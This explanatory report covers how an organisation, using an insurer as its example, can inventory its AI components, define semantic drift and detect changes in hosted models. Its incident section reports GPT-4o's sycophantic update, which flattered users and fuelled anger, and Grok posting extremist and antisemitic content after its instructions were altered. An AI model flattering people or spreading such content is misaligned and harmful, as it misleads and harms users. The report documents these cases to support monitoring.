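A bill can earn all 20 points for required fields while containing nothing of use to a buyer. The four fields in that category hold the name of the file format, the format's version, a serial number and the version number of the bill. These describe the document itself, so the tool can fill them in without any information about the model. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only two of them at the top level of the file, the format's name, which must always be "CycloneDX", and the format's version.

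Other fields can also be filled in but uninformative. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 bills (0.22%) had more than placeholder text there. If the insurer required vendors to supply a valid bill with a description, nearly all the bills in the study would pass.

Some of the information missing from the bills is probably on the model pages. None of the bills recorded a model's intended use, but at least some of the 97,940 model pages very likely mentioned one. The tool may have failed to extract it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its limitations may affect which fields appear. The scores therefore reflect both the model pages and the tool. Differences between models are more informative because the same tool processed them all. Technical limitations were listed in 49% of bills for models with both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7%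 for models with neither.

The study covers only models on a public website, so it gives no direct evidence about closed models. Still, a tool that reads public pages would find no weights for closed models and often little about their training data.

### Finding the components

An organisation has to find out which AI systems it uses before it can write bills of materials for them. Starting from critical activities keeps the search manageable, because a list of every program with an AI feature would be long and mostly trivial. The insurer might begin with deciding claims, answering calls and reporting to its regulator. For each activity, an analyst follows a real case from start to finish and asks where staff got the information they used at each step. A burst-pipe claim would lead the analyst to the claims assistant, the call notes and the loss adjusters' report, but would miss tools used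 only in unusual cases, such as the chatbot some handlers use to translate foreign-language emails.

The analyst then reads the contracts behind those activities. These contracts name the model provider and the vendor of the call software, and may list subcontractors that handle personal data. But if the vendor added the call summariser in an update after the insurer signed the contract, the contract might not mention it. The contracts also omit the fraud scorer, because the insurer built it itself.

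Engineers can fill some of these gaps by searching the insurer's code and configuration for providers' endpoints, model names, access keys and the software libraries that connect to hosted models. This search shows whether each system uses an alias or a pinned version, and which reserve models appear in its routing rules. The engineers also need to search settings stored outside the main code, because staff can often change a model name there without changing the program. They will still find nothing about software that vendors run on their own servers.

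Network logs record which outside addresses the company's computers contact, while identity logs record which services employees sign in to with work accounts. If the six handlers open the free chatbot on office computers, it will appear in the network logs but not in the identity logs, because the handlers use personal accounts. Neither log covers a handler's own phone on a mobile network. The logs also do not show what employees used a service for, so an analyst cannot tell whether someone who visited a chatbot asked for slide titles or translated a claim. Expense records can show subscriptions that staff bought with company cards, but not free tools.

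Supplier questionnaires are the main way to find embedded and indirect dependencies. The insurer can ask which models a product uses, who provides them, whether the supplier can change them without notice and what happens if they become unavailable. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers could also require suppliers to know what is in their products and answer specific queries, even if the suppliers do not share a full bill of materials. They compare this with a US requirement that government contractors certify that they do not use hardware from three Chinese companies. A supplier can more easily say whether any part of its product uses a particular provider than list every component, and a contractor affected by the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic would need that answer. However, a supplier can answer only from its own records, and the answer goes out of date when it changes models.

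Staff interviews can reveal unapproved tools and what people use them for. "What would slow you down if it disappeared tomorrow?" is a better opening question than "Do you use AI?", because employees may not think of a translation button as AI. They may also hide a tool if they expect to be punished for using it. To encourage honest answers, managers could promise not to discipline anyone for what they report, and could offer an approved alternative.

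Counts of unapproved tools are therefore likely to be too low. Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many tools both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one search finds n₁ tools, another finds n₂ and m tools appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the insurer finds 20 tools in its network logs and 15 through interviews, with 12 in both. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the searches found 23 different tools, so they probably missed about two. The method assumes that finding a tool in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Someone who uses a tool on a private phone to avoid the logs may also not mention it in an interview, in which case the true number is higher.

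### Mapping what relies on what

In this example, the insurer's list of suppliers includes the provider of the model behind its claims assistant, the vendor of its call software and the firm of loss adjusters. The insurer learns from the questionnaires that the call software and the loss adjusters' report tool also use that provider's models. All three suppliers' services therefore depend on one model provider, although the suppliers look independent on the list.

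The insurer can represent these relations as a graph, with arrows running from each item to the things it relies on. The table lists the arrows in a simplified version of this graph.

| Item | Relies on |
|---|---|
| Deciding claims | Claims assistant, loss adjusters |
| Handling complaints | Call summariser |
| Claims assistant | Model A, fraud scorer |
| Loss adjusters | Report tool |
| Report tool | Model A |
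| Call summariser | Model B |
| Model A | Model provider |
| Model B | Model provider |

To trace a failure, an analyst marks the failed item and every item that relies on it directly, then marks everything that relies on those items, and continues until there is nothing new to mark. In graph terms, a failure can reach every item that has a path of arrows leading to the failed one.

If Model A fails, the analyst first marks the claims assistant and the report tool, then claims decisions and the loss adjusters. The failure reaches claims decisions by two routes, so even with a reserve model for the assistant, the insurer would still be waiting for damage reports. If the whole provider fails, the analyst also marks the call summariser and complaints handling, leaving only the fraud scorer unmarked. The map needs separate items for models and providers because one can fail without the other,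 as in the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models.

A trace marks everything a failure might affect, which is often more than it will affect. The insurer can narrow the result by labelling each arrow by whether it concerns availability, behaviour or permission. For example, an hour's outage of the report tool would hardly matter, because damage reports take days to write, but a lasting change in how the tool describes damage could alter payments. The trace can also stop at an item protected by a tested fallback, provided the fallback does not rely on whatever has failed.

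Fallbacks that work separately may fail together if they need the same people. Covering for the claims assistant would take 18 people. If writing call notes by hand would take another 10, and the insurer can move 20 employees from other duties, it can cover either loss but not both. The map shows that a failure at the model provider would cause both losses on the same day.

If the call software's vendor had refused to name its model provider, the insurer could have added an item called "unknown provider" and run the trace twice, first treating the unknown provider as a separate company and then as the provider that the insurer already uses. If the second trace had reached many more critical activities than the first, the insurer would have had a good reason to press the vendor for an answer or to make disclosure a condition of renewing the contract.

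### Keeping the inventory current

CISA advises producers to issue a new bill of materials with every new version or update of their software. It acknowledges that hosted software changes so often that this could overwhelm producers and customers. An inventory needs fewer changes, because a new model version may not change the owner, the activity or the fallback. The insurer can avoid some rework by linking each inventory entry to the latest bill instead of copying in details such as version numbers.

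Several kinds of event should still prompt the insurer to check an entry:

- A provider announces that it will retire a model, or moves an alias to a new one.
- A vendor adds an AI feature to existing software, changes its model provider or revises its terms.
- The insurer gives a system a new tool, a new source of data or more freedom to act.
- The person responsible for a component leaves or changes jobs.
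- A government order or court ruling affects who may use a model.
- An incident or a test of a fallback reveals a component that the inventory lacks.

Some important changes happen gradually and without notice, such as when handlers stop editing drafted letters. Only regular reviews can catch these changes, so each entry should show who last confirmed it and when. The insurer might review the claims assistant every three months and the call summariser once a year, and leave out the chatbot that a manager uses for slide titles.

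### Legal duties to keep inventories

If the insurer operates in the European Union, it must already keep a related record, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to maintain a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services from outside providers. The European Commission (2024) set standard templates for this register. The Official Journal of the European Union's *General requirements for the templates of the register of information* (2024) defines ICT services as digital and data services that users receive through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. The definition does not mention AI, but a hosted model seems to fit it.

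The templates rank each provider by its distance from the financial firm, with direct providers at rank 1 and their subcontractors at higher numbers. The vendor of the insurer's call software would have rank 1, and the vendor's model provider could have rank 2. A register that includes these subcontractors can reveal a shared provider that would not appear in a list of direct vendors.

Firms must also give supervisors the register on request. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, they must also report in a timely manner any planned contracts that support critical or important functions. For the 2026 submission, the Central Bank of Ireland asked for data as at 31 December 2025 (*Reporting Registers of Information*), and the Dutch central bank set a deadline of 20 March (DNB, 2026). European supervisors use the registers to decide which technology providers are critical to the financial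 sector. The burden differs between countries. In Belgium, only a limited number of companies had to submit data in 2026 (FSMA, *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers*).

A DORA register is a useful starting point for an AI inventory, but it would miss some of the insurer's AI components. It covers contracts with outside providers, so it would omit the insurer's own fraud scorer and the free chatbot that handlers use through personal accounts. It would probably also omit the loss adjusters' report tool, because the insurer buys inspections from them, not a digital service. If a vendor switched models in January, register data from the previous December would not show the change.

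Other EU laws require documentation of what products contain. According to CISA, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The AI Act requires technical documentation of system components and training data, but Friedman and Leiserson point out that it does not require an AI bill of materials. Such a bill of materials could still reduce the paperwork. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that SPDX could represent 13 of 14 types of information that the Act requires for registering high-risk systems. The exception was the relationship between a system and the parties that tested it.

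In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to update their inventories of AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of them, with exceptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The requirement would not cover a private insurer, but an inventory organised by use, unlike a register of outside contracts, could list the insurer's fraud scorer.

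## What semantic drift is

Researchers and engineers have not agreed on a definition of semantic drift. For organisations that rely on deployed AI systems, a workable definition is a lasting change in what a system's outputs mean or lead to, for comparable inputs, beyond the system's normal variation. An inventory can stay accurate while the outputs of the components it lists change in this way.

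Each condition excludes something that people could mistake for drift. If a storm brings the insurer more emails about flooded homes, the inputs are no longer comparable. If the same email gets different labels on the same day, the difference may be run-to-run variation. A fault that spoils only one batch of emails is not lasting. If the assistant replaces "receipt missing" with "no receipt attached", the meaning is the same. An output leads to a decision or action, such as a refusal letter.

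The definition covers improvements as well as faults, whether or not the change was planned. If the insurer rewrites the assistant's instructions and the assistant then refuses fewer valid claims, its outputs have drifted from the old baseline. The insurer would welcome that change and record a new baseline.

### Other uses of the term

Some authors use "semantic drift" for a fault within a single answer. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for detecting synthetic content, applies the term to generated texts that leave the subject of the prompt and lose quality as they get longer. The insurer's call summariser, for example, might describe the first half of a 40-minute call correctly and then add matters that nobody discussed. A system that never changes can make this error every day, and it would count as drift in the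 monitoring sense only if notes on comparable calls began to stray from the subject more than they used to.

Software engineers also use the term when business words and database fields lose their meaning. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes a retailer whose system stored physical items, gift cards and promotions all as "products". Its developers could no longer explain the totals the system calculated. Staff at the insurer might similarly start marking withdrawn claims as "closed", a status that once meant the claim had been paid. This would not change any AI component, but if the insurer later retrained its fraud scorer on those records, the scores could change, and that change would be semantic drift.

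*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) describes semantic drift as outputs diverging from their original intent. This is closer to the monitoring sense, but intent is harder to measure than a baseline. The insurer may never have written down which label it intended for each kind of email, but it can record the labels the assistant gave last month.

### Changes in inputs, correct answers and outputs

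Three symbols help separate the kinds of change. For the claims assistant, X is an email, Y is the label the assistant gives it, and Z is the correct label. P(X) is how often each kind of email arrives. P(Z|X) is how often each label is correct for a given kind of email, and P(Y|X) is how often the assistant gives each label to that kind. "Old" means the baseline period and "new" means a later one.

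- Data drift is a change in the inputs: P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X).
- Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input: P_old(Z|X) ≠ P_new(Z|X).
- A change in the system is a change in its outputs for the same input: P_old(Y|X) ≠ P_new(Y|X).

Semantic drift is a lasting change in P(Y|X), the probability of output Y given input X, that alters what the outputs mean or lead to. If m(Y) is the meaning of an output, or the decision that follows from it, semantic drift can be written as P_old(m(Y)|X) ≠ P_new(m(Y)|X). The term does not include data drift or concept drift, although either can make a system's results worse.

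The insurer cannot tell these changes apart by counting refusals, because the count depends on both P(X) and P(Y|X). The table shows two ways refusals could rise from 400 to 600 a day.

| Situation | Small claims | Large claims | Total labelled "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3,000 emails, 5% labelled "refuse" | 1,000 emails, 25% labelled "refuse" | 400 |
| After a storm | 2,000 emails, 5% labelled "refuse" | 2,000 emails, 25% labelled "refuse" | 600 |
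| After a change in the system | 3,000 emails, 10% labelled "refuse" | 1,000 emails, 30% labelled "refuse" | 600 |

After the storm, the assistant treats each kind of claim as it did before, but it refuses more claims overall because more of them are large. In the last row, the emails are the same as on an ordinary day, but the assistant refuses more of both kinds of claim. Comparing refusal rates within each kind of claim distinguishes the two cases.

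The result also depends on what the insurer counts as the input. If X is the customer's email, a new edition of the policy documents or a retrained fraud scorer can change P(Y|X), and the insurer may have caused the drift. If X is the complete request that the insurer's software sends to the model provider, including the instructions and retrieved passages, any change in P(Y|X) must come from the provider's side. Measuring both would help the insurer find where a change began.

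Semantic drift is different from a change in the model itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines a model change as a difference between the model's weights in a baseline period and its weights later. The paper lists many changes that providers may make behind an endpoint, including further training, new system prompts, different chips and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. A provider could retrain a model without altering any of the insurer's labels, and a new system prompt could alter hundreds of them without any change to the weights. Statistical tests can detect many such changes from a model's answers alone, but a positive result only gives the insurer a reason to check whether its labels have shifted.

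Definitions of concept drift vary too. Chung and colleagues define it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, P(X,Z) in the notation above. Since P(X,Z) = P(X) × P(Z|X), their definition also includes data drift. One of their examples is facial recognition during the coronavirus pandemic, when systems had to recognise people in masks. The images changed but each person's identity did not, so under the narrower definitions this is data drift.

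### Run-to-run variation

P(Y|X) is a probability because an unchanged system can answer the same input in different ways. Nicholson measured this variation by sending the same prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each and dividing the number of different texts by the number of runs. At a temperature of 0, the result was 24% for GPT-4o mini (about seven different texts in 30 runs) and 9% for a small Llama model (about three). At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

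These figures probably overstate how much a claims assistant would vary. Nicholson compared only wording, so differently worded texts with the same meaning counted as different. Many of the prompts were also open-ended, such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden. An assistant that chooses among three labels has far less room to vary. The paper is also inconsistent about which Llama model was tested. Nicholson calls run-to-run variation "baseline behavioural drift", which is confusing because this variation is not a change over time.

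Run-to-run variation largely averages out over many emails. Suppose 200 of the day's emails are borderline, and the assistant labels each of them "refuse" half the time. If the insurer processed the same emails repeatedly, the assistant would label between about 86 and 114 of those 200 "refuse" in 95% of the runs. An individual customer's result would depend on chance, which is a problem in itself, but a rise of 200 refusals would need another explanation.

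A system can also become less consistent without becoming less accurate on a single try. Suppose the assistant always labels the same 90% of emails correctly and always gets the others wrong. After an update, it has a 90% chance of labelling each email correctly on each try. A test that sends each email once would give about the same score before and after the update. But the share of emails labelled correctly five times out of five would fall from 90% to about 59%, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. This is semantic drift because P(Y|X) has changed. Customers with simple claims would notice it first.

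The insurer can measure normal variation with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system. Suppose it sends 1,000 old emails to the assistant twice in one day and 30 labels differ. If 35 labels differ from the first set a month later, the insurer has little evidence of drift. If 90 differ, normal variation is unlikely to explain the difference. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that many drift studies lack such a check. If a study reports that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, readers need to know how much that rate would differ between two samples from the unchanged model.

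### Four test cases

If the insurer's drafting tool replaces "we are unable to pay your claim" with "we cannot pay your claim", the wording has changed but the decision has not, so this is not semantic drift. Stranger wording can be harder to judge because its effect depends on who reads it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because the model had begun to use such creatures in its metaphors. A goblin metaphor would be harmless in a note that only claims handlers read, but in a letter refusing to pay for a burst boiler it could lead to a complaint, and the insurer could reasonably count it as drift.

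Suppose a new law gives customers 60 days to report a theft instead of 30, but the assistant still refuses claims that arrive on day 45. This is concept drift, because the correct answer has changed and the output has not. A monitor that compares outputs with a baseline would not detect the error.

The definition of semantic drift is more useful if it excludes this case, even though the label "refuse" now leads to an unlawful refusal, because the remedies differ. Engineers respond to semantic drift by looking for what changed in the system. When the law changes, someone who keeps up with it has to update the instructions, the policy documents and the baseline, and the outputs ought to change.

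Suppose 400 of the 4,000 daily emails are in Polish. The assistant used to label 40 of these "refuse" and now labels 80, while refusals among all other emails have fallen from 360 to 320. The total is still 400, but P(Y|X) has changed for both groups, and customers who write in Polish are now twice as likely to get a refusal label. The insurer would miss this semantic drift if it watched only the total.

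Mentions of goblins in OpenAI's ChatGPT were concentrated in a similar way. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with that personality as without it. An average across kinds of behaviour can hide a change, just as an average across customers can. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score did not change.

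**New reasons for the same action.** Suppose the assistant gives a reason with each label. It used to refuse certain claims because customers had reported them late, and now refuses the same claims because the policy excludes the cause of the damage. If nobody reads the reasons, the change has no consequences. If handlers copy them into refusal letters, customers will dispute a different point and may need different evidence. The reason is then part of what the output means, so the change is semantic drift even though the number of refusals is the same.

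An experiment with computer programs suggests that explanations and actions can be only loosely connected. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming exercises and edited the exercises in up to ten steps, for example by replacing "characters" with "phonemes". They used embeddings to measure how far each explanation had moved from the model's explanation of the original exercise, on a scale where 0 means identical wording and texts more than about 0.30 apart sound noticeably different to a reader. More than half of the explanations that had moved by 0.30 or more came with programs that still passed the original tests.

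The explanations shifted because the researchers edited the prompts, so the experiment is not evidence of drift over time. Passing the tests was also not always a success, because the tests came from the original exercise. A pass meant that the model had reused its old solution, sometimes for a task that now required a different one. The result is still a reason to score the assistant's labels and explanations separately, because a large shift in explanations is weak evidence that decisions have changed.

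### Outdated knowledge

A language model learns from data that ends at its training cutoff, and some of the facts in that data stop being true afterwards. If the new law on reporting thefts came into force after the cutoff, the model would have learned only the old deadline. The insurer could supply the new deadline through retrieved policy documents, but if it forgot to update them, the model could repeat the old deadline.

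Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, define this problem with a formula. If a(f, t) is the correct answer about fact f at time t, and c is the model's training cutoff, the fact has drifted when

a(f, c) ≠ a(f, now)

The formula does not require the model to change. It describes a form of concept drift, measured from the date the model stopped learning.

The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about who held certain posts, such as head of government or head coach, and who owned certain companies. They put these to six open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. When asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for example, Llama 2 named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique.

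Outdated answers looked as confident as correct ones. The researchers tested several existing methods for detecting wrong answers, including some that look for signs of uncertainty, such as token probabilities spread over many options or answers that vary between attempts. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a drifted fact above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The existing methods scored 0.49 to 0.57. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) trained to recognise drifted facts scored 0.83 to 0.95.

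The probe seems to have detected something about the models' knowledge, not just the wording of the questions. The researchers also gave identical questions to pairs of models, one trained before a fact changed and one after. The probe's score was higher for the earlier model in at least 97.5% of comparisons.

These small models answered short questions without looking anything up, so the scores may not apply to a large model with access to current documents. The insurer could not use the probe on a hosted model anyway, because the insurer cannot read that model's internal activity. It would get a more dependable warning from someone who follows changes in the law than from the model's apparent confidence.

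### Documented changes and their causes

Several AI companies have publicly explained why their systems' outputs changed. Outsiders usually cannot check these explanations, and the companies may be slower to publish changes that nobody noticed. Still, the explanations include dates and causes that customers could hardly have discovered themselves.

#### Serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 to three faults in its serving infrastructure. In one, which began on 5 August, routing software sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August.

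The 16% figure is for one fault in its worst hour, and the effect varied widely between customers. On Amazon's cloud service, the share never exceeded 0.18%. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server, so a minority of users had repeated trouble while others had none.

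On 25 August, a configuration error began to give high probabilities to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, which were easy to notice. A different error, in the software that chooses the next token, was harder to notice because it sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Suppose this happened when the model was labelling an email and gave "pay" a probability of 67%, "investigate" 24% and "refuse" 9%. Without "pay", the assistant would choose "investigate" about 73% of the time and "refuse" about 27%, and the insurer would receive a valid label with no error message.

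Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. The company began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

#### Changes in training

An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes together caused this. One of them rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users marked with a thumbs-up, which probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

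Before its release, the update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. User ratings had helped cause the problem, so they were a poor warning of it.

The models' habit of mentioning goblins also came from training, but it spread over months and across several models. OpenAI had rewarded its models for writing in the playful style of the "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it later examined, that reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The habit then appeared in answers written without that personality, perhaps because OpenAI reused some of the models' own answers as training material. OpenAI noticed the words in November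 2025 but did not find them especially alarming. By the time it traced the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. The insurer could miss a change this slow if it replaced its baseline with every new version.

#### Changed instructions

Three times in 2025, modified instructions changed what the chatbot Grok posted on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed the February and May incidents on unauthorised changes to the system prompt (The Decoder, 2025). In May, Grok posted about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

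xAI promised to publish its prompts and tighten its reviews, but on 7 July a software update added outdated instructions to Grok. These led the chatbot to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones, and it made antisemitic remarks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. If so, a developer who used the same model with different instructions would probably have seen no change.

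The July update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Whether a change that short counts as lasting is debatable, and no fixed threshold exists. If emails arrived evenly through the day, the insurer would sort nearly 2,700 of them in 16 hours. It might set a short threshold for refusals, which can harm customers quickly, and a longer one for the style of call notes.

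#### Changes to the product around the model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a decline in the quality of Claude Code in March and April 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks before it answers, because some users had faced long delays. It restored the higher setting on 7 April after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

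Two other changes made Claude Code's results worse. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so the model no longer had access to its reasons for earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

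These changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. A company that called the same models through the API would therefore have seen no change in its own software, but its developers could have had worse results from Claude Code for weeks. As in 2025, the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic's tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

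### Before-and-after studies

Outsiders can look for changes without relying on a company's account by testing a model, waiting and testing it again. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and, according to Kaplan, found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions again and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan considers this repeat test the closest published counterpart to a null test. Those models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but it was early evidence that behaviour could change within three months under the same product name.

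Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same alias. Kaplan reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests.

Two tests cannot show when a change happened, whether it was sudden or gradual, or whether it came from the model's weights, its instructions or the serving software. Kaplan also notes that none of the published before-and-after studies he reviewed states how small a change it could have detected. This omission matters more when a study reports a small change or none than when it reports a large reversal.

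The settings used in a comparison can also hide a change. Kaplan gave two small open models further training on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. Its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and a shift appeared only at 90%.

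Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, and large hosted models may respond differently. But the experiment illustrates how a model's weights can change while its outputs stay the same. Such a change becomes semantic drift only when it affects the outputs. If the insurer tested such a model only with reasoning on, it would not find out how the outputs might change when someone turned the reasoning down to save money.

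## Detecting that the model behind a service has changed

A customer cannot inspect a hosted model, but can test whether the probability distribution of an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of requests is the same now (Q) as it was in a baseline period (P). A difference does not by itself show semantic drift, since P and Q can differ in wording alone. Testing whether P = Q is easier than testing for semantic drift, because nobody has to judge what the answers mean.

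### Two-sample tests

An unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing one old answer with one new answer proves little. A two-sample test compares a batch of old answers with a batch of new ones. It produces a p-value, the probability that an unchanged system would show a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose the insurer sends one borderline email to its claims assistant 10 times in January and gets one "refuse", then sends it 10 times in February and gets five. A permutation test pools the 20 answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 10, and calculates the difference in refusals each time. Over thousands of splits, the groups differ by four or more refusals about 14% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.14, which is weak evidence of a change. With 40 answers a month in the same proportions (4 refusals, then 20),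 the p-value falls below 0.001.

A false alarm occurs when the test indicates a change in an unchanged system, and a miss occurs when it fails to detect a real one. Users choose the false-alarm rate in advance, often 5%, by concluding that the system has changed whenever the p-value is below 0.05. The test's power is the probability that it detects a particular change. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses, unless the user collects more samples.

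False alarms accumulate when tests run often. If the insurer ran an independent test every week at the 5% level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a similar problem in software that monitors models used for scoring. A standard test, rerun after every new observation, gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

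*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple remedy of dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests, the threshold would be about 0.001. Li instead keeps a running score that starts at 1. If nothing changes, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it.

### Model Equality Testing

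*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares two sources using only the text of their answers. The sources can be one endpoint at two times, or an endpoint and a trusted copy of the model. In the paper's simulations, models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, giving about 10 answers per fragment from each source.

The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines three averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

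MMD = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer)

Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to 0. A permutation test shows whether 6 is larger than chance would produce.

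The simulated changes included quantisation (storing the model's weights less precisely) and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify generated text. The test's median power against these changes was 77.4%. Its power was much lower against the mildest quantisation, from 32 to 16 bits per weight.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with the original. They flagged 11 endpoints as different from the original, and each audit cost less than $1. Some flagged endpoints differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that alter outputs.

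Liang co-founded Together AI, one of those providers. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider learned the results before publication. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, as did Azure's and Deepinfra's. The results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how any of these companies run their models today.

### Log-probability tracking

The text of an answer shows only which token the software picked at each position. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to detect changes with very short requests:

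1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request several times, because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed. One reason is that other customers' requests on the same server affect the calculation.
3. Average each token's log-probability over the old responses and over the new ones. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
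4. Calculate the average gap between the old and new averages.
5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance would produce a gap that large.

With n as the number of tokens and ā_i as the average log-probability of token i, the gap in the fourth step is

S = (1/n) × Σ_i |ā_i(old) − ā_i(new)|

Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 to −0.46, −1.31 and −2.38. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.03, so their mean, S, is 0.06. This could be strong evidence of a change on an endpoint with very steady values, but it could be ordinary variation on a noisy one.

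#### The TinyChange benchmark

The researchers also built TinyChange, a benchmark for measuring how small a change a test can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by training them further, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. They compared log-probability tracking with equality testing and with an accuracy test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

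The AUC in the table is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a comparison between the original and an altered model than to a comparison between two samples of the original. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
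| Small accuracy test | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the difference in cost is more certain than the difference in detection. Log-probability tracking had its clearest advantage on small changes. It worked well when the researchers removed only one weight in 1,024, whereas the accuracy test required removing one in 16 and equality testing required removing half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of further training that changes the weights very little. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply exactly to the much larger models that companies rent.

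#### Results on live endpoints

Many providers do not return log-probabilities. In a survey of OpenRouter, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% (164) of the 710 endpoints they could reach. Providers can also restrict requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens per request to GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This minimum makes each test more expensive.

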